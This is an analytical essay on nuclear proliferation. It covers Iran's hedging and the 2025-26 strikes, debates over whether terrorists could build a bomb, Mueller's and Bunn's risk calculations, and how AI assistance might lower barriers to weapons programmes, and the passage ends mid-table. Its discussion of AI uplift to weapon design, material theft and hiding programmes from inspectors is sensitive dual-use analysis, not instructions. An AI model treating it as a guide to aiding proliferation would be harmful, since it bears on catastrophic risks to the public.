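Iran had much of the technology for years, but no one has shown that it built a weapon. It says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press report in Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but the United States left it in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which the IAEA says no other state without nuclear weapons has done.

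Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedging" for building up nuclear technology under the legal cover of a civilian programme while putting off a decision about weapons. Iran's behaviour between 2003 and 2025 fitted this well. Hedging gives a government some of the influence of a nuclear power at lower risk, but also gives its enemies a reason to attack before it decides.

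Public debate about Iran often confused breakout time with the time needed to build a weapon. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. That figure covered only the fissile material, which Iran would still have had to turn into a weapon. Fuhrmann estimates that a bomb that an aircraft could deliver would take 6 to 12 months to build once the material was ready. He also told McClatchy News that a country planning to use its weapon at once would probably take safety shortcuts and finish somewhat sooner.

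The total could be shorter than the sum of the two periods if Iran had already prepared the other parts of a weapon, which outsiders would have trouble knowing. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment requires large plants or produces detectable emissions, whereas weaponisation can take place in small laboratories. Officials like to use breakout time partly because they can calculate it from what inspectors see. Estimating weaponisation time involves more guesswork and depends on intelligence about people and workshops.

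The basis for calculating Iran's breakout time was lost in June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. These dates come from IAEA head Rafael Grossi's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report* (2026).

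The last figures for Iran's stockpile date from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report, gives 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The 60 per cent uranium would be enough for several weapons if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) cautions that the 440.9 kg is an IAEA estimate for 13 June, not a measure of what Iran has today.

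President Trump claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, while an early intelligence assessment found that they had delayed it by a few months. These assessments were partly about different things. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the main enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. But most of the work of enrichment is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent, so a state that still had such uranium could finish enriching it with a much smaller plant than it had needed before.

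By late November 2026, seventeen months had passed without public evidence of an Iranian weapon. This does not show that the early assessment of a few months' delay was too pessimistic, because that delay would matter only if Iran had then tried to build a bomb. The United States and Israel also attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war that further damaged nuclear sites and interrupted any work under way. The heaviest fighting had died down by April, but no peace agreement followed.

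Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites, although they visited the power station at Bushehr in September. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In his report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency lacks the evidence to tell, so his statement doesn't mean that Iran has diverted any.

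The agency is especially worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In June 2026 Grossi said there was a "widespread impression" that the stock of 60 per cent uranium was still near Isfahan. Iran's breakout time could be short if it has both the stock and a working plant there, but much longer if either is unusable. Nobody outside Iran can say publicly which is true.

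### What can bombing remove?

Bombing is most effective against large, fixed plants, which take years to build and are hard to hide. It can make them unusable. Replacing them takes time and money, and a government that expects another attack may decide not to rebuild. Air strikes therefore add to both the industrial and the organisational barriers.

Air strikes are less effective against fissile material than against enrichment plants. A container of enriched uranium is far easier to move than a plant, and the attacker has to know where the container is. Bombs may bury the uranium under rubble, which delays its owner but also keeps inspectors from counting it. Air strikes cannot erase explicit knowledge. Killing experienced people, as Israel did with several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, removes some tacit knowledge, but Iran has trained thousands of nuclear specialists over several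 decades.

The experts who spoke to McClatchy News after the strikes doubted that force could stop a determined state in the long run. Elena Sokova, head of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, said that bombing delays a programme but leaves the potential to rebuild it. Nancy Gallagher of the University of Maryland said that trying to deny countries the means to build a weapon may make them want one more. Delay can still help if a government changes or negotiations succeed in the meantime. In Iran's case, neither had produced an agreement on its nuclear programme by November 2026.

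The attacks also left the outside world with much less information about Iran's nuclear sites. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at the sites almost every day. Iran has chosen to keep them out since, and cites the attacks as its justification. Asharq Al-Awsat's *American Institute Detects Fortified Iranian Underground Site* (2026) reports that Iran will not give access until the war has permanently ended. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors' return and that Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement.

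Meanwhile, Iran is building an underground site between Isfahan and Natanz, according to the same article. Construction started in December 2025 and has moved unusually fast. The Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that found the site in satellite images, says it may be for missiles or other weapons but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November 2026 that the country had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). A third campaign would have to hit deeper targets, with less reliable information about what was in them.

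## Could a terrorist group build one?

Only states have built nuclear weapons so far. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call it "virtually inconceivable" that a terrorist group could make its own fissile material, so the debate is about a group that relies on material from a state's stocks. Such a group would have to obtain the material, turn it into a crude device, and deliver and detonate the device without being caught.

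Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, who studied nuclear security at Harvard, think a capable terrorist group might be able to build a nuclear weapon. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the likelihood is vanishingly small and that exaggerated fear of it has led to harmful policies. Michael Levi, whose book *On Nuclear Terrorism* came out in 2007, accepts that it is possible but stresses how many things could go wrong for the group.

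### The case that a group could do it

Bunn and Wier say that a nuclear explosion would be among the hardest attacks a terrorist group could attempt. But they see little reason to be confident that a sophisticated group would fail once it had enough fissile material.

Sceptics often point to Iraq. In 1998 the German analyst Karl-Heinz Kamp argued that if countries with vast resources had struggled to build a bomb, a small group would hardly find it easier. Bunn and Wier reply that he is confusing producing fissile material with making a bomb from it. Iraq spent its billions on producing the material, which a group with stolen material would not need to do. They also think sceptics have a reliable missile warhead in mind, when a group would need only a single crude device.

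Iraq's experience supports only part of this reply, because its crash programme of 1990 already had highly enriched uranium but made almost no progress in the few months before the Gulf War.

Official American assessments mostly agree with Bunn and Wier. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small group with no access to secret literature "could possibly" design and build a crude device. It put the cost at less than a million dollars, excluding the fissile material, and estimated tens of millions for a state. The difference suggests how much a government's higher standards add to the work. In 1998 the Department of Defense went further and said that terrorists with fissile material could "likely" produce a device. In 2001 the CIA saw a real possibility that al-Qaeda could develop one.

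Five former American weapons designers, led by J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, examined the question in 1987. Bunn and Wier call the resulting paper perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment, partly because its authors held a range of views and had to negotiate a common statement. The designers concluded that people who had never worked on nuclear weapons could build a crude device, but only if they met several demanding conditions. The team would almost certainly need at least three or four specialists, drawn from several technical fields, and might well need more.

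Estimates of how large a team would be needed still vary widely. Bunn (2008), in *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, cites a published scenario in which 19 people work for about a year, and thinks some crude devices would probably require less. Some senior Russian officials have denied that terrorists could build a device even if they had the nuclear material.

Bunn and Wier also cite practical demonstrations. Two of them, the Nth Country Experiment and John Aristotle Phillips's student paper, produced designs that nobody built. A third began when Joseph Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked the American weapons laboratories whether terrorists with fissile material could make a working bomb. They said yes, and a few months later they built a device, without the nuclear material, from parts they had bought legally. This is good evidence that the parts are not a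 serious barrier, but it is little evidence about the skills of a terrorist group, because weapons laboratory staff chose and assembled the parts.

### The case that it would probably fail

Levi points out that a group has to complete every stage of a plot, while its opponents need to stop it only once. In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, Potter explains that Levi applies Murphy's Law to the terrorists, assuming that whatever can go wrong for them might well go wrong. No single defence has to be very good. According to the Wilson Center's account of a talk by Levi, even small increases in the chance of failure at each stage can together greatly reduce the overall risk.

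Levi agrees with Bunn and Wier that design is not the hard part, but he draws a different conclusion. At the Wilson Center, he compared published information about bombs to car manuals, which do not enable readers to build a car in a garage. He also objected to the assumption that a group able to obtain fissile material would have the scientific and engineering skills to use it. The two tasks require different people, and a group good at crime or violence may have no competent engineers.

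Levi's other argument is that a terrorist group might prefer conventional explosives, which it knows how to use, to a nuclear project that would take years and probably fail. Several analysts have found that many groups, including al-Qaeda, choose their tactics cautiously. Their members may be willing to die, but not in an operation that achieves nothing. Times Higher Education's *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, another review of the book, reports Levi's complaint that worst-case analysis makes the terrorist "ten feet tall". He thinks real terrorists are more like five feet tall, short of resources and as likely as anyone to make mistakes.

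He illustrates the point with the drug trade. American officials estimated that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. Smugglers can accept those odds because they send many shipments and the profits cover the losses. A group with only one stock of fissile material would lose everything if the authorities seized it.

Mueller agrees with much of this and goes further. He doubts that al-Qaeda had any serious nuclear programme, and thinks there may be no real black market where terrorists could buy nuclear materials.

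### What did Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda achieve?

Bunn and Wier describe Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as the most capable and best-financed terrorist groups to have pursued nuclear weapons. Both tried to buy weapons or material on the black market, according to Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). Neither is known to have obtained any fissile material.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had trained scientists among its members and wealth estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. It looked for nuclear weapons in Russia and bought land in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium, but its nuclear efforts failed. It did make nerve gas, which is much easier than building a nuclear weapon, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

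Al-Qaeda had fewer scientists. A former member testified in an American court that it had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. It also tried to make nerve gas with its own people, and decided that this had "resulted in a waste of effort and money". Mueller, quoted in Econlib (2011), says a computer seized in Afghanistan in 2001 showed that the group's research budget for weapons of mass destruction was some $2,000 to $4,000, nearly all of it for primitive chemical work. The computer may not have recorded everything the group spent, but the sum is tiny even compared with the Office of Technology Assessment's low estimate for a crude device.

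Bunn and Wier accept that al-Qaeda's nuclear work was unsophisticated and that losing its base in Afghanistan in 2001 badly disrupted it. But they argue that some of al-Qaeda's leaders understood technology and that the group could have recruited people with the skills it lacked. They also cite David Albright's study of captured documents, which concluded that the programme had posed a serious threat while it lasted. They think a team the size of a single al-Qaeda cell might be able to build a crude device, so the group would not have needed a large organisation or a permanent base.

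Mueller can cite these two cases as rich and determined groups that got almost nowhere. Bunn and Wier can argue that the groups failed mainly because they never obtained fissile material, so nobody found out what they could have done with it. The two failures are modest evidence that fissile material is difficult to obtain, but they are no evidence about the difficulty of the later stages.

### Mueller's one in a million

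Mueller turned the idea of a chain of tasks into a calculation. He listed about twenty things that a group would have to do, from obtaining the material to setting off the device. He then supposed that it had an even chance of succeeding at each, which he considered generous. The chance of completing all twenty is one half multiplied by itself twenty times:

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million.

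The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the number he chose for each task.

| Chance of success at each task | Chance of completing all twenty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | About 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 1 in 2 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 70 per cent | About 1 in 1,250 |
| 80 per cent | About 1 in 87 |
| 90 per cent | About 1 in 8 |

Nobody has data to show whether 50 or 80 per cent is closer to the truth, yet success is about 12,000 times as likely at 80 per cent as at 50. The estimate also depends on the number of tasks. If Mueller had combined his twenty tasks into ten and kept the chance of completing each at 50 per cent, the overall chance of success would have been about one in a thousand.

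The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, like coin tosses. But a group with good leaders, money and competent engineers is more likely than other groups to succeed at each task, so a group that succeeds at one is also more likely to succeed at the others.

Suppose that one group in ten is very capable and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each task, while the other nine have about a 46 per cent chance. The average chance at each task is still about 50 per cent. But the capable group has about a 1 in 8 chance of completing the whole chain, so a group picked at random has a chance of about 1 in 80. Almost all of the risk comes from the capable group. These numbers are invented, but they show that an average can be misleading when groups differ a lot.

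Levi's point about skills limits this objection. If obtaining the material and building the device require quite different abilities, a group's success at one is weaker evidence that it would succeed at the other. The tasks would still not be fully independent, but few groups would be excellent at everything. Bunn and Wier's argument holds only if at least one group is, or can hire the people it lacks.

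Mueller's figure is also based on a group getting only one try at each task. If it could try every task twice, its chance at each would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, and its chance of completing all twenty would rise to about 1 in 300. With three tries it would be about 1 in 14. A group can retry some tasks, such as recruiting an engineer. Other failures end the project, because the police arrest the members or the group loses its only material. Every extra attempt also takes time and gives the authorities another chance to notice.

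Mueller's figure of one in a million is therefore not a measurement of the risk, but his calculation shows that many fairly likely steps can be very unlikely to all succeed. People easily forget this when they consider each step separately and find it possible.

### Bunn's 29 per cent

Bunn used the same kind of multiplication but reached a very different result. His model multiplies the number of groups, how often each tries to obtain a weapon or material, and the share of attempts that lead to an explosion. As "one plausible estimate", he supposed that there are two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year.

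Half of these attempts are thefts, and about a quarter of the thefts succeed. Another 30 per cent are black-market purchases, of which one in five succeeds. In the remaining 20 per cent, the group asks a government for help and has a one in twenty chance of getting it. Overall, one attempt in five succeeds. A group that succeeds then has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with a working bomb and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it.

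- Chance that one attempt leads to an attack: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056
- Chance of an attack in one year, with 0.6 attempts expected: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034
- Chance of an attack in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

By coincidence, 29 per cent was also the average answer when Senator Richard Lugar polled security experts in 2005.

Bunn's model avoids some of the problems with Mueller's calculation. It allows for repeated attempts, and it has only three steps, so small errors in the same direction at every step distort the result much less than they would over Mueller's twenty. But its inputs are no better supported, as Bunn largely admits. He counted three to six known attempts in fifteen years, which would mean a yearly chance of an attempt of 10 to 20 per cent for each group, but he chose 30 per cent because he assumed that others had gone undetected.

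The model's assumptions about theft are harder to justify. Thefts account for nearly two thirds of its successful acquisitions, yet Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists stealing fissile material or arranging its theft. Terrorists are known to have tried the black market, but he concedes that a 20 per cent success rate there may seem too high. None of the known cases of stolen material seems to have involved a real buyer. He warns that this could be misleading, because competent thieves who already have a buyer may be the ones who do not get caught.

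He found no evidence that any group had asked a government for a bomb. He explains that a government would probably refuse because it would be giving its most powerful weapon to people it could not control, and if investigators traced the weapon back, the retaliation would almost certainly destroy the regime.

The 40 per cent chance of producing a working bomb matters as much as any other input, but it isn't based on any historical record. It reflects the judgement Bunn and Wier defend in their article. A reader persuaded by Levi would choose a much lower number.

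The next table shows how the result changes with different inputs. Bunn calculated the first and third results himself, and the others follow from his formula.

| Inputs | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| Bunn's example | 29 per cent |
| Only as many attempts as the known cases suggest | 11 to 21 per cent |
| Half the chance of acquiring material and half the chance of making a bomb | 8 per cent |
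| Fewest attempts (10 per cent a year), and only one in twenty succeeds in acquiring material | About 3 per cent |

A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007) called Bunn's calculation detailed and plausible. But someone who accepts the model and thinks fissile material is very hard to acquire could choose inputs like those in the last row, which put the risk at about a tenth of Bunn's figure.

### Does the absence of an attack settle it?

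Twenty years have passed since Bunn published his model, and no terrorist group has set off a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through those years without an attack was about 50 per cent if his estimate of 3.4 per cent a year was right throughout, and almost 100 per cent if Mueller was right. Somebody who thought the two equally credible in 2006 should now favour Mueller by about two to one, which is a small shift for twenty years of evidence.

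The record is stronger evidence against the most alarming forecasts. According to Econlib, the physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 2007 that there was an 87 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city within ten years, from terrorism or other causes. No such explosion occurred.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, argue that nobody should put a number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of many accidents. For a rare event, analysts can sometimes reason from similar events they know more about. But nuclear terrorism has never happened, and the few known thefts and failed purchases are too different from one another to be much help. They class nuclear terrorism, along with an invasion by hostile aliens, as a "virtual risk".

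Published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism range from one in three billion to more than one in two. The gap is partly due to the estimates measuring different things. The lower figure, from Mueller, matches the chance of completing twenty tasks with a one in three chance of success at each. That is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the yearly risk for the whole world. Converting it to a yearly risk would still leave the estimates far apart.

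Downes and Hobbs still think models are useful for showing where experts disagree and what to study next. Bunn wanted much the same from his model. He wrote that nobody could calculate the risk reliably and invited readers to put in their own numbers, but many remembered only his 29 per cent estimate.

A precise figure may also matter less than the dispute suggests. Lewis, in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, noticed that when Levi debated the probability with Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar who considers the danger very high, both said the exact answer was not important. Even a small chance of such a catastrophe is worth worrying about. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1 per cent chance over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. But at Mueller's estimate of one in a million per attempt, with the six attempts Bunn expects in a decade, the expected loss would be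 about $24 million, which would justify very little spending. Governments may not need to know whether the risk is 3 per cent or 30, but it matters whether it is practically zero.

### Guarding the material

Bunn, Wier and Levi all think that protecting fissile material should come first. Potter quotes Levi's description of state stockpiles as the "gateways to nuclear terrorism". Mueller worries less about the danger, but his argument also depends on material being very hard to get. If governments guarded it badly, one of the most difficult tasks on his list would become much easier.

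In the models, halving the chance of acquiring material has the same effect as halving the chance of building a device or delivering it. But concentrating on protecting material is more practical because, as Bunn points out, governments know where their stocks are, whereas stolen material could be anywhere and a small group working on a device would be hard to find. Good protection also helps the later defences, because fewer thefts leave police and intelligence agencies with fewer plots to follow.

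Bunn used his model to compare two policies. In the first, better security halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40 per cent less likely to succeed, and discourages a fifth of the attempts. The risk over ten years falls from 29 to 14 per cent. In the second, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and makes the others 40 per cent less likely to succeed. This lowers the risk to about 15 per cent, almost the same as the first policy. Bunn gives 9.4 per cent because he mistakenly applies the 40 per cent cut to the yearly probability instead of the probability for each attempt.

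In 2006 the world had more than 2,300 tonnes of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium in more than forty countries, most of it in Russia and the United States. By 2005 the IAEA had recorded 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium that the governments concerned had confirmed. Bunn says there were other seizures that governments would not confirm, and nobody knows how many thefts went undetected. Downes and Hobbs add that states report to the IAEA's database voluntarily, so the number of recorded cases isn't a reliable measure of whether theft is becoming more or less common.

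Security has improved since then. Between 2010 and 2016 governments held four Nuclear Security Summits and spent billions of dollars on the problem, according to Downes and Hobbs. They reduced their use of highly enriched uranium, strengthened protection at nuclear sites, passed new laws and installed equipment to detect smuggled material. No binding global rules existed when Bunn wrote, but an amended treaty that took effect in 2016 requires its members to protect their nuclear material. Each government still decides most of the details.

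Protecting nuclear material takes more than equipment. Potter reports Levi's view that the main limits are human. Staff have to take security seriously every day, and political leaders have to keep paying for it even though nothing happens when it works. Governments also need to know how much material they have to protect it well. When Levi wrote, some countries had never carried out a physical inventory of their stocks. War can undo even thorough accounting, as it has in Iran.

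## Which of these barriers could AI assistance lower?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of text and can explain technical subjects and write computer code. Systems called agents use these models to plan and carry out many steps on their own. By late 2026, agents could work for hours at a time on software and other engineering done on a computer. Most published judgements about AI and nuclear weapons date from before agents were this capable.

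An AI model gives uplift only if it raises a builder's chance of success above what it would be with libraries, ordinary software and hired experts. A government that already employs reactor engineers gains little from a chatbot that can explain reactors. There is hardly any direct evidence about uplift in real weapons programmes. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found few historical cases to examine, so it relied on a year of surveys and interviews with experts.

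### What could AI change in each barrier?

AI affects explicit knowledge most directly, because models learn from documents. They can find and explain public information much faster than a person in a library can. The Nth Country physicists, for example, could have spent less time sorting useful publications from useless ones. But models can't reliably supply secret information, and Bajema and Zarka point out that public models sometimes give plausible but false answers. Noticing these errors takes considerable expertise. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers.

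Agents have weakened this objection in fields such as software, where an agent can run its own program, see that it fails and try again. Weapon designers without test results can't check their work this way. An agent might help a team reach a plausible design sooner, but the team, like the Nth Country physicists, could not tell whether the design would work.

In a paper accompanying the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT argues that AI could speed up weapon design, but only with a great deal of data on how nuclear weapons perform. The United States has the most such data, and Russia, Britain and France could also benefit, so "the rich will get richer". China is a possible exception. It has the money and computers but less test data, and could advance very rapidly if it obtained more or resumed full-scale testing. Long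 thinks that without performance data, AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread. His argument is stronger for compact, efficient warheads than for a crude device, because a crude design leaves more room for error.

Experts disagree more about tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog think AI may reduce the need for it by guiding less experienced people through work that once required specialists. In their worst case, AI systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can turn some expert knowledge into written advice and help people work out what went wrong. But they say it cannot supply the dexterity and intuition of an experienced technician, and may create a need for new tacit knowledge because teams have to learn to work with it.

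AI assistance would probably help more with some skills than with others. Models can learn from the huge public record of problems and solutions in ordinary engineering trades, but nuclear weapons work has left no comparable record. The people who made Fogbank did not fully understand why their process worked, so a model trained on every document they left would have had the same gap. Agents that work only on a computer don't change this, but robots that could do skilled manual work might. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to take on more hands-on tasks as it is combined with robotics.

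AI cannot create fissile material. In another paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes that Manhattan Project scientists already understood that the bomb had no essential secret that could be guarded to stop its spread. Efforts to control nuclear weapons have therefore focused on material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) also identifies access to nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious group. The forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, drew on workshops it held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reaches the same judgement, but it reports on the same workshops, which the forum funded.

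These two reports therefore count as one fairly narrow piece of evidence. The workshops excluded weapon design, partly because studying it would have required classified information, and they did not cover state programmes. Case Lackner and Kara cite Bunn and Wier's 2006 article for the claim that a group might build a crude device from public information. If public documents already contain enough for a crude device, a model can save a group time and confusion, but it can't supply much that the group could not have found without it.

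AI could still lower the material barrier indirectly, by helping thieves. The experts worried mainly that models can combine large amounts of scattered public information about nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI as a possible accelerant of existing threats, not a source of entirely new ones, and calls its findings preliminary. Some experts doubted that the newest models added much, because older software could also sift through data quickly. That doubt is less convincing now that agents can do more with what they find. But Case Lackner and Kara note that an attack on the highest-risk sites would probably still require people to get past armed guards and fortified barriers.

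The effect on industrial equipment is harder to judge. Allison and Herzog expect AI and 3D printing together to weaken export controls by letting a state make more of its own parts. The state would still need people to install the machines and keep them running. But if Kemp is right that a basic centrifuge needs only ordinary manufacturing and well-run research, engineering help might benefit a state's enrichment plant more than its weapon design, because inexperienced programmes have lost the most time on the plant.

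Agents can also take over some planning, record-keeping and analysis, so a programme might need fewer specialists. But they would not have fixed the worst management problems. Saddam Hussein's managers hid their failures from him and could have hidden them from an AI system too. Bajema and Zarka add that experts in AI and in nuclear engineering rarely work in the same teams, and that bureaucratic inertia may slow attempts to combine them. A secret programme also has to avoid detection, and AI could help both the state hiding it and the people looking for it.

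### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog argue that a state hiding a weapons programme may benefit from AI sooner than the inspectors trying to detect it. Companies improve general-purpose AI because customers pay for it, and a model that gets better at mathematics, coding and science also becomes more useful to a weapons programme, even if nobody intended that. Detection tools have few commercial buyers. Governments and international agencies develop them slowly, usually after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme led to wider inspection powers, and the exposure of the Khan network led to better analysis of trade data. A promising tool may then go unused for years while officials test it and argue over sovereignty and commercial secrecy.

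To explore where this could lead, they give each side a score. P(t) is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time t, and D(t) is the world's ability to detect a secret programme. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at 20 − 50 = −30. A negative value means detection is ahead. They chose these starting values to express the general view that detectors have a meaningful lead today, and the points do not measure anything outside the model.

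P then grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate, g, is 0.23 a year in the Limited AI scenario, 0.33 in Disruptive AI and 1.19 in Transformative AI. Without the ceiling, P would double about every three years in the first scenario, every 25 months in the second and every seven months in the third. Allison and Herzog based the slowest rate on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, and the fastest on an observation that some AI capabilities double every seven months. Detection improves in two steps, by 5 points after three years and by 4 more after seven.

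In the Limited AI scenario, P reaches 55 and overtakes D after about 6.3 years. A further formula turns the gap into a chance of detection:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Allison and Herzog print this formula with opposite signs in different places, but the version above fits their text and reproduces their results. The 0.10 is the minimum risk of discovery they assume for any secret programme. They also assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years, reasoning that about ten technologically advanced states without nuclear weapons might each have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in any year.

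Multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance that an attempt goes undetected, and summing over ten years, gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts for Limited AI. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or 16 per cent.

Allison and Herzog then vary the scenarios in two ways. In a detection "moonshot", governments raise D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and each point of advantage counts for more. With "opportunism", attempts become up to four times as frequent once proliferators are far ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. The dates in the second column for the two faster scenarios follow from Allison and Herzog's formula.

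| Scenario | Detection falls behind after | Basic result | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot almost removes the risk when AI develops slowly, but does little in the fastest scenario because most of its improvements arrive too late. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest early in detection. If AI advances very fast, they think controls on AI models and efforts to reduce states' desire for a bomb would achieve more.

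### What do the model's results depend on?

Allison and Herzog describe the index as a heuristic for organising thinking about the race and about policy choices, "not intended as a predictive tool". They use several scenarios because they have little confidence in any single set of inputs. The percentages show what follows from their assumptions, not how likely a secret bomb is.

In the detection formula, the chance of detection rises steeply, from 21 per cent when detectors trail by 5 points to 89 per cent when they lead by 5. The basic results are therefore roughly 0.045 undetected attempts for every year that detectors are behind. They depend almost entirely on when the two curves cross, and so on the assumed starting points and growth rates.

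At the starting gap of 30 points, fewer than one secret programme in 100,000 would escape detection, which is hard to reconcile with how much of Iraq's programme went unnoticed before 1991. Widening the gap by starting P at 10 instead of 20 would reduce the Limited AI risk from 16 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but the Transformative AI risk only from 33 to 31 per cent. Allison and Herzog describe their results as robust to changes in the starting gap, which is true of Transformative AI but not of Limited AI.

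Some of Allison and Herzog's advice also looks less well supported. The moonshot's near-perfect result under Limited AI depends partly on the ten-year limit, because by their formula proliferators would overtake the improved detectors about four months after the decade ended. By the same formula, raising the floor on detection from 10 to 15 per cent would reduce the risk in the fastest scenario by only about 6 per cent, not by half as they write.

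The model's biggest omission is fissile material. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that material and physics limit what even very advanced AI could do, but they represent those limits only by the ceiling of 120. This ceiling is about twice the level that ordinary detection reaches, so it never prevents proliferators from getting ahead. The model also counts undetected attempts rather than finished weapons, so a secret programme as unsuccessful as Libya's would add as much to the modelled risk as one that produced a bomb.

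Progress in AI agents makes the Limited AI scenario, in which models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student, look less likely. It is much weaker evidence that more capable AI would make a nuclear program easier to hide, because an enrichment plant does not become harder to find in proportion to the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Montgomery makes a similar point about 3D printing, noting that a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of conventional ones.

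### The case for a small net effect

Montgomery expects AI and other emerging technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons over time. Getting access to a technology is only the first of his four stages, and states have often failed at the later ones. He also expects that if AI made proliferation much easier, exporters, inspectors and intelligence agencies would respond, as they did after earlier failures. He borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for a system like this, in which actors' responses to one another often limit change.

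He thinks that AI at first glance even favours the people trying to stop proliferation, because it can pick out anomalies in large collections of data for analysts to check. But he is cautious about this too, because analysts may not trust results that an AI system cannot explain, and a government could use fake images or documents as cover. He also thinks detection agencies will need purpose-built systems rather than ready-made ones. That point supports Allison and Herzog, because a weapons programme can benefit from the same commercial models as everyone else.

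Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's historical cases involved hardware, whereas AI is cheap and already widespread, so most states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison is not very close, because racing drones is good practice for flying military ones, but using AI models does not prepare anyone to run an enrichment plant. Their stronger point is that AI itself may teach some of the skills that earlier buyers of nuclear technology lacked.

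Montgomery's own history also shows that the reaction can come late. Exporters tightened their rules only after Iraq's programme, and later the Khan network, had been running for years. A delayed reaction may keep the number of new nuclear states low, but it does not take weapons away from a state that has already built them, such as North Korea.

AI agents weaken Montgomery's argument about a state's ability to absorb new technology. A government short of engineers could use agents for some engineering work without first building the universities and industries that train engineers. Agents do little about dependence on foreign suppliers, weak motivation or the reactions of other governments. They could also help inspectors if inspection agencies adopt them quickly enough.

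### Would a faster design mean an earlier bomb?

The order and timing of the work matter. Suppose that a state needs eight years to produce its fissile material and three years to design a weapon, and that it works on both at once. For simplicity, this example leaves out manufacturing and assembly.

| Situation | Material | Design | Both ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 8 years | 3 years | 8 years |
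| AI halves the design time | 8 years | 1.5 years | 8 years |
| AI also saves one year on the plants | 7 years | 1.5 years | 7 years |
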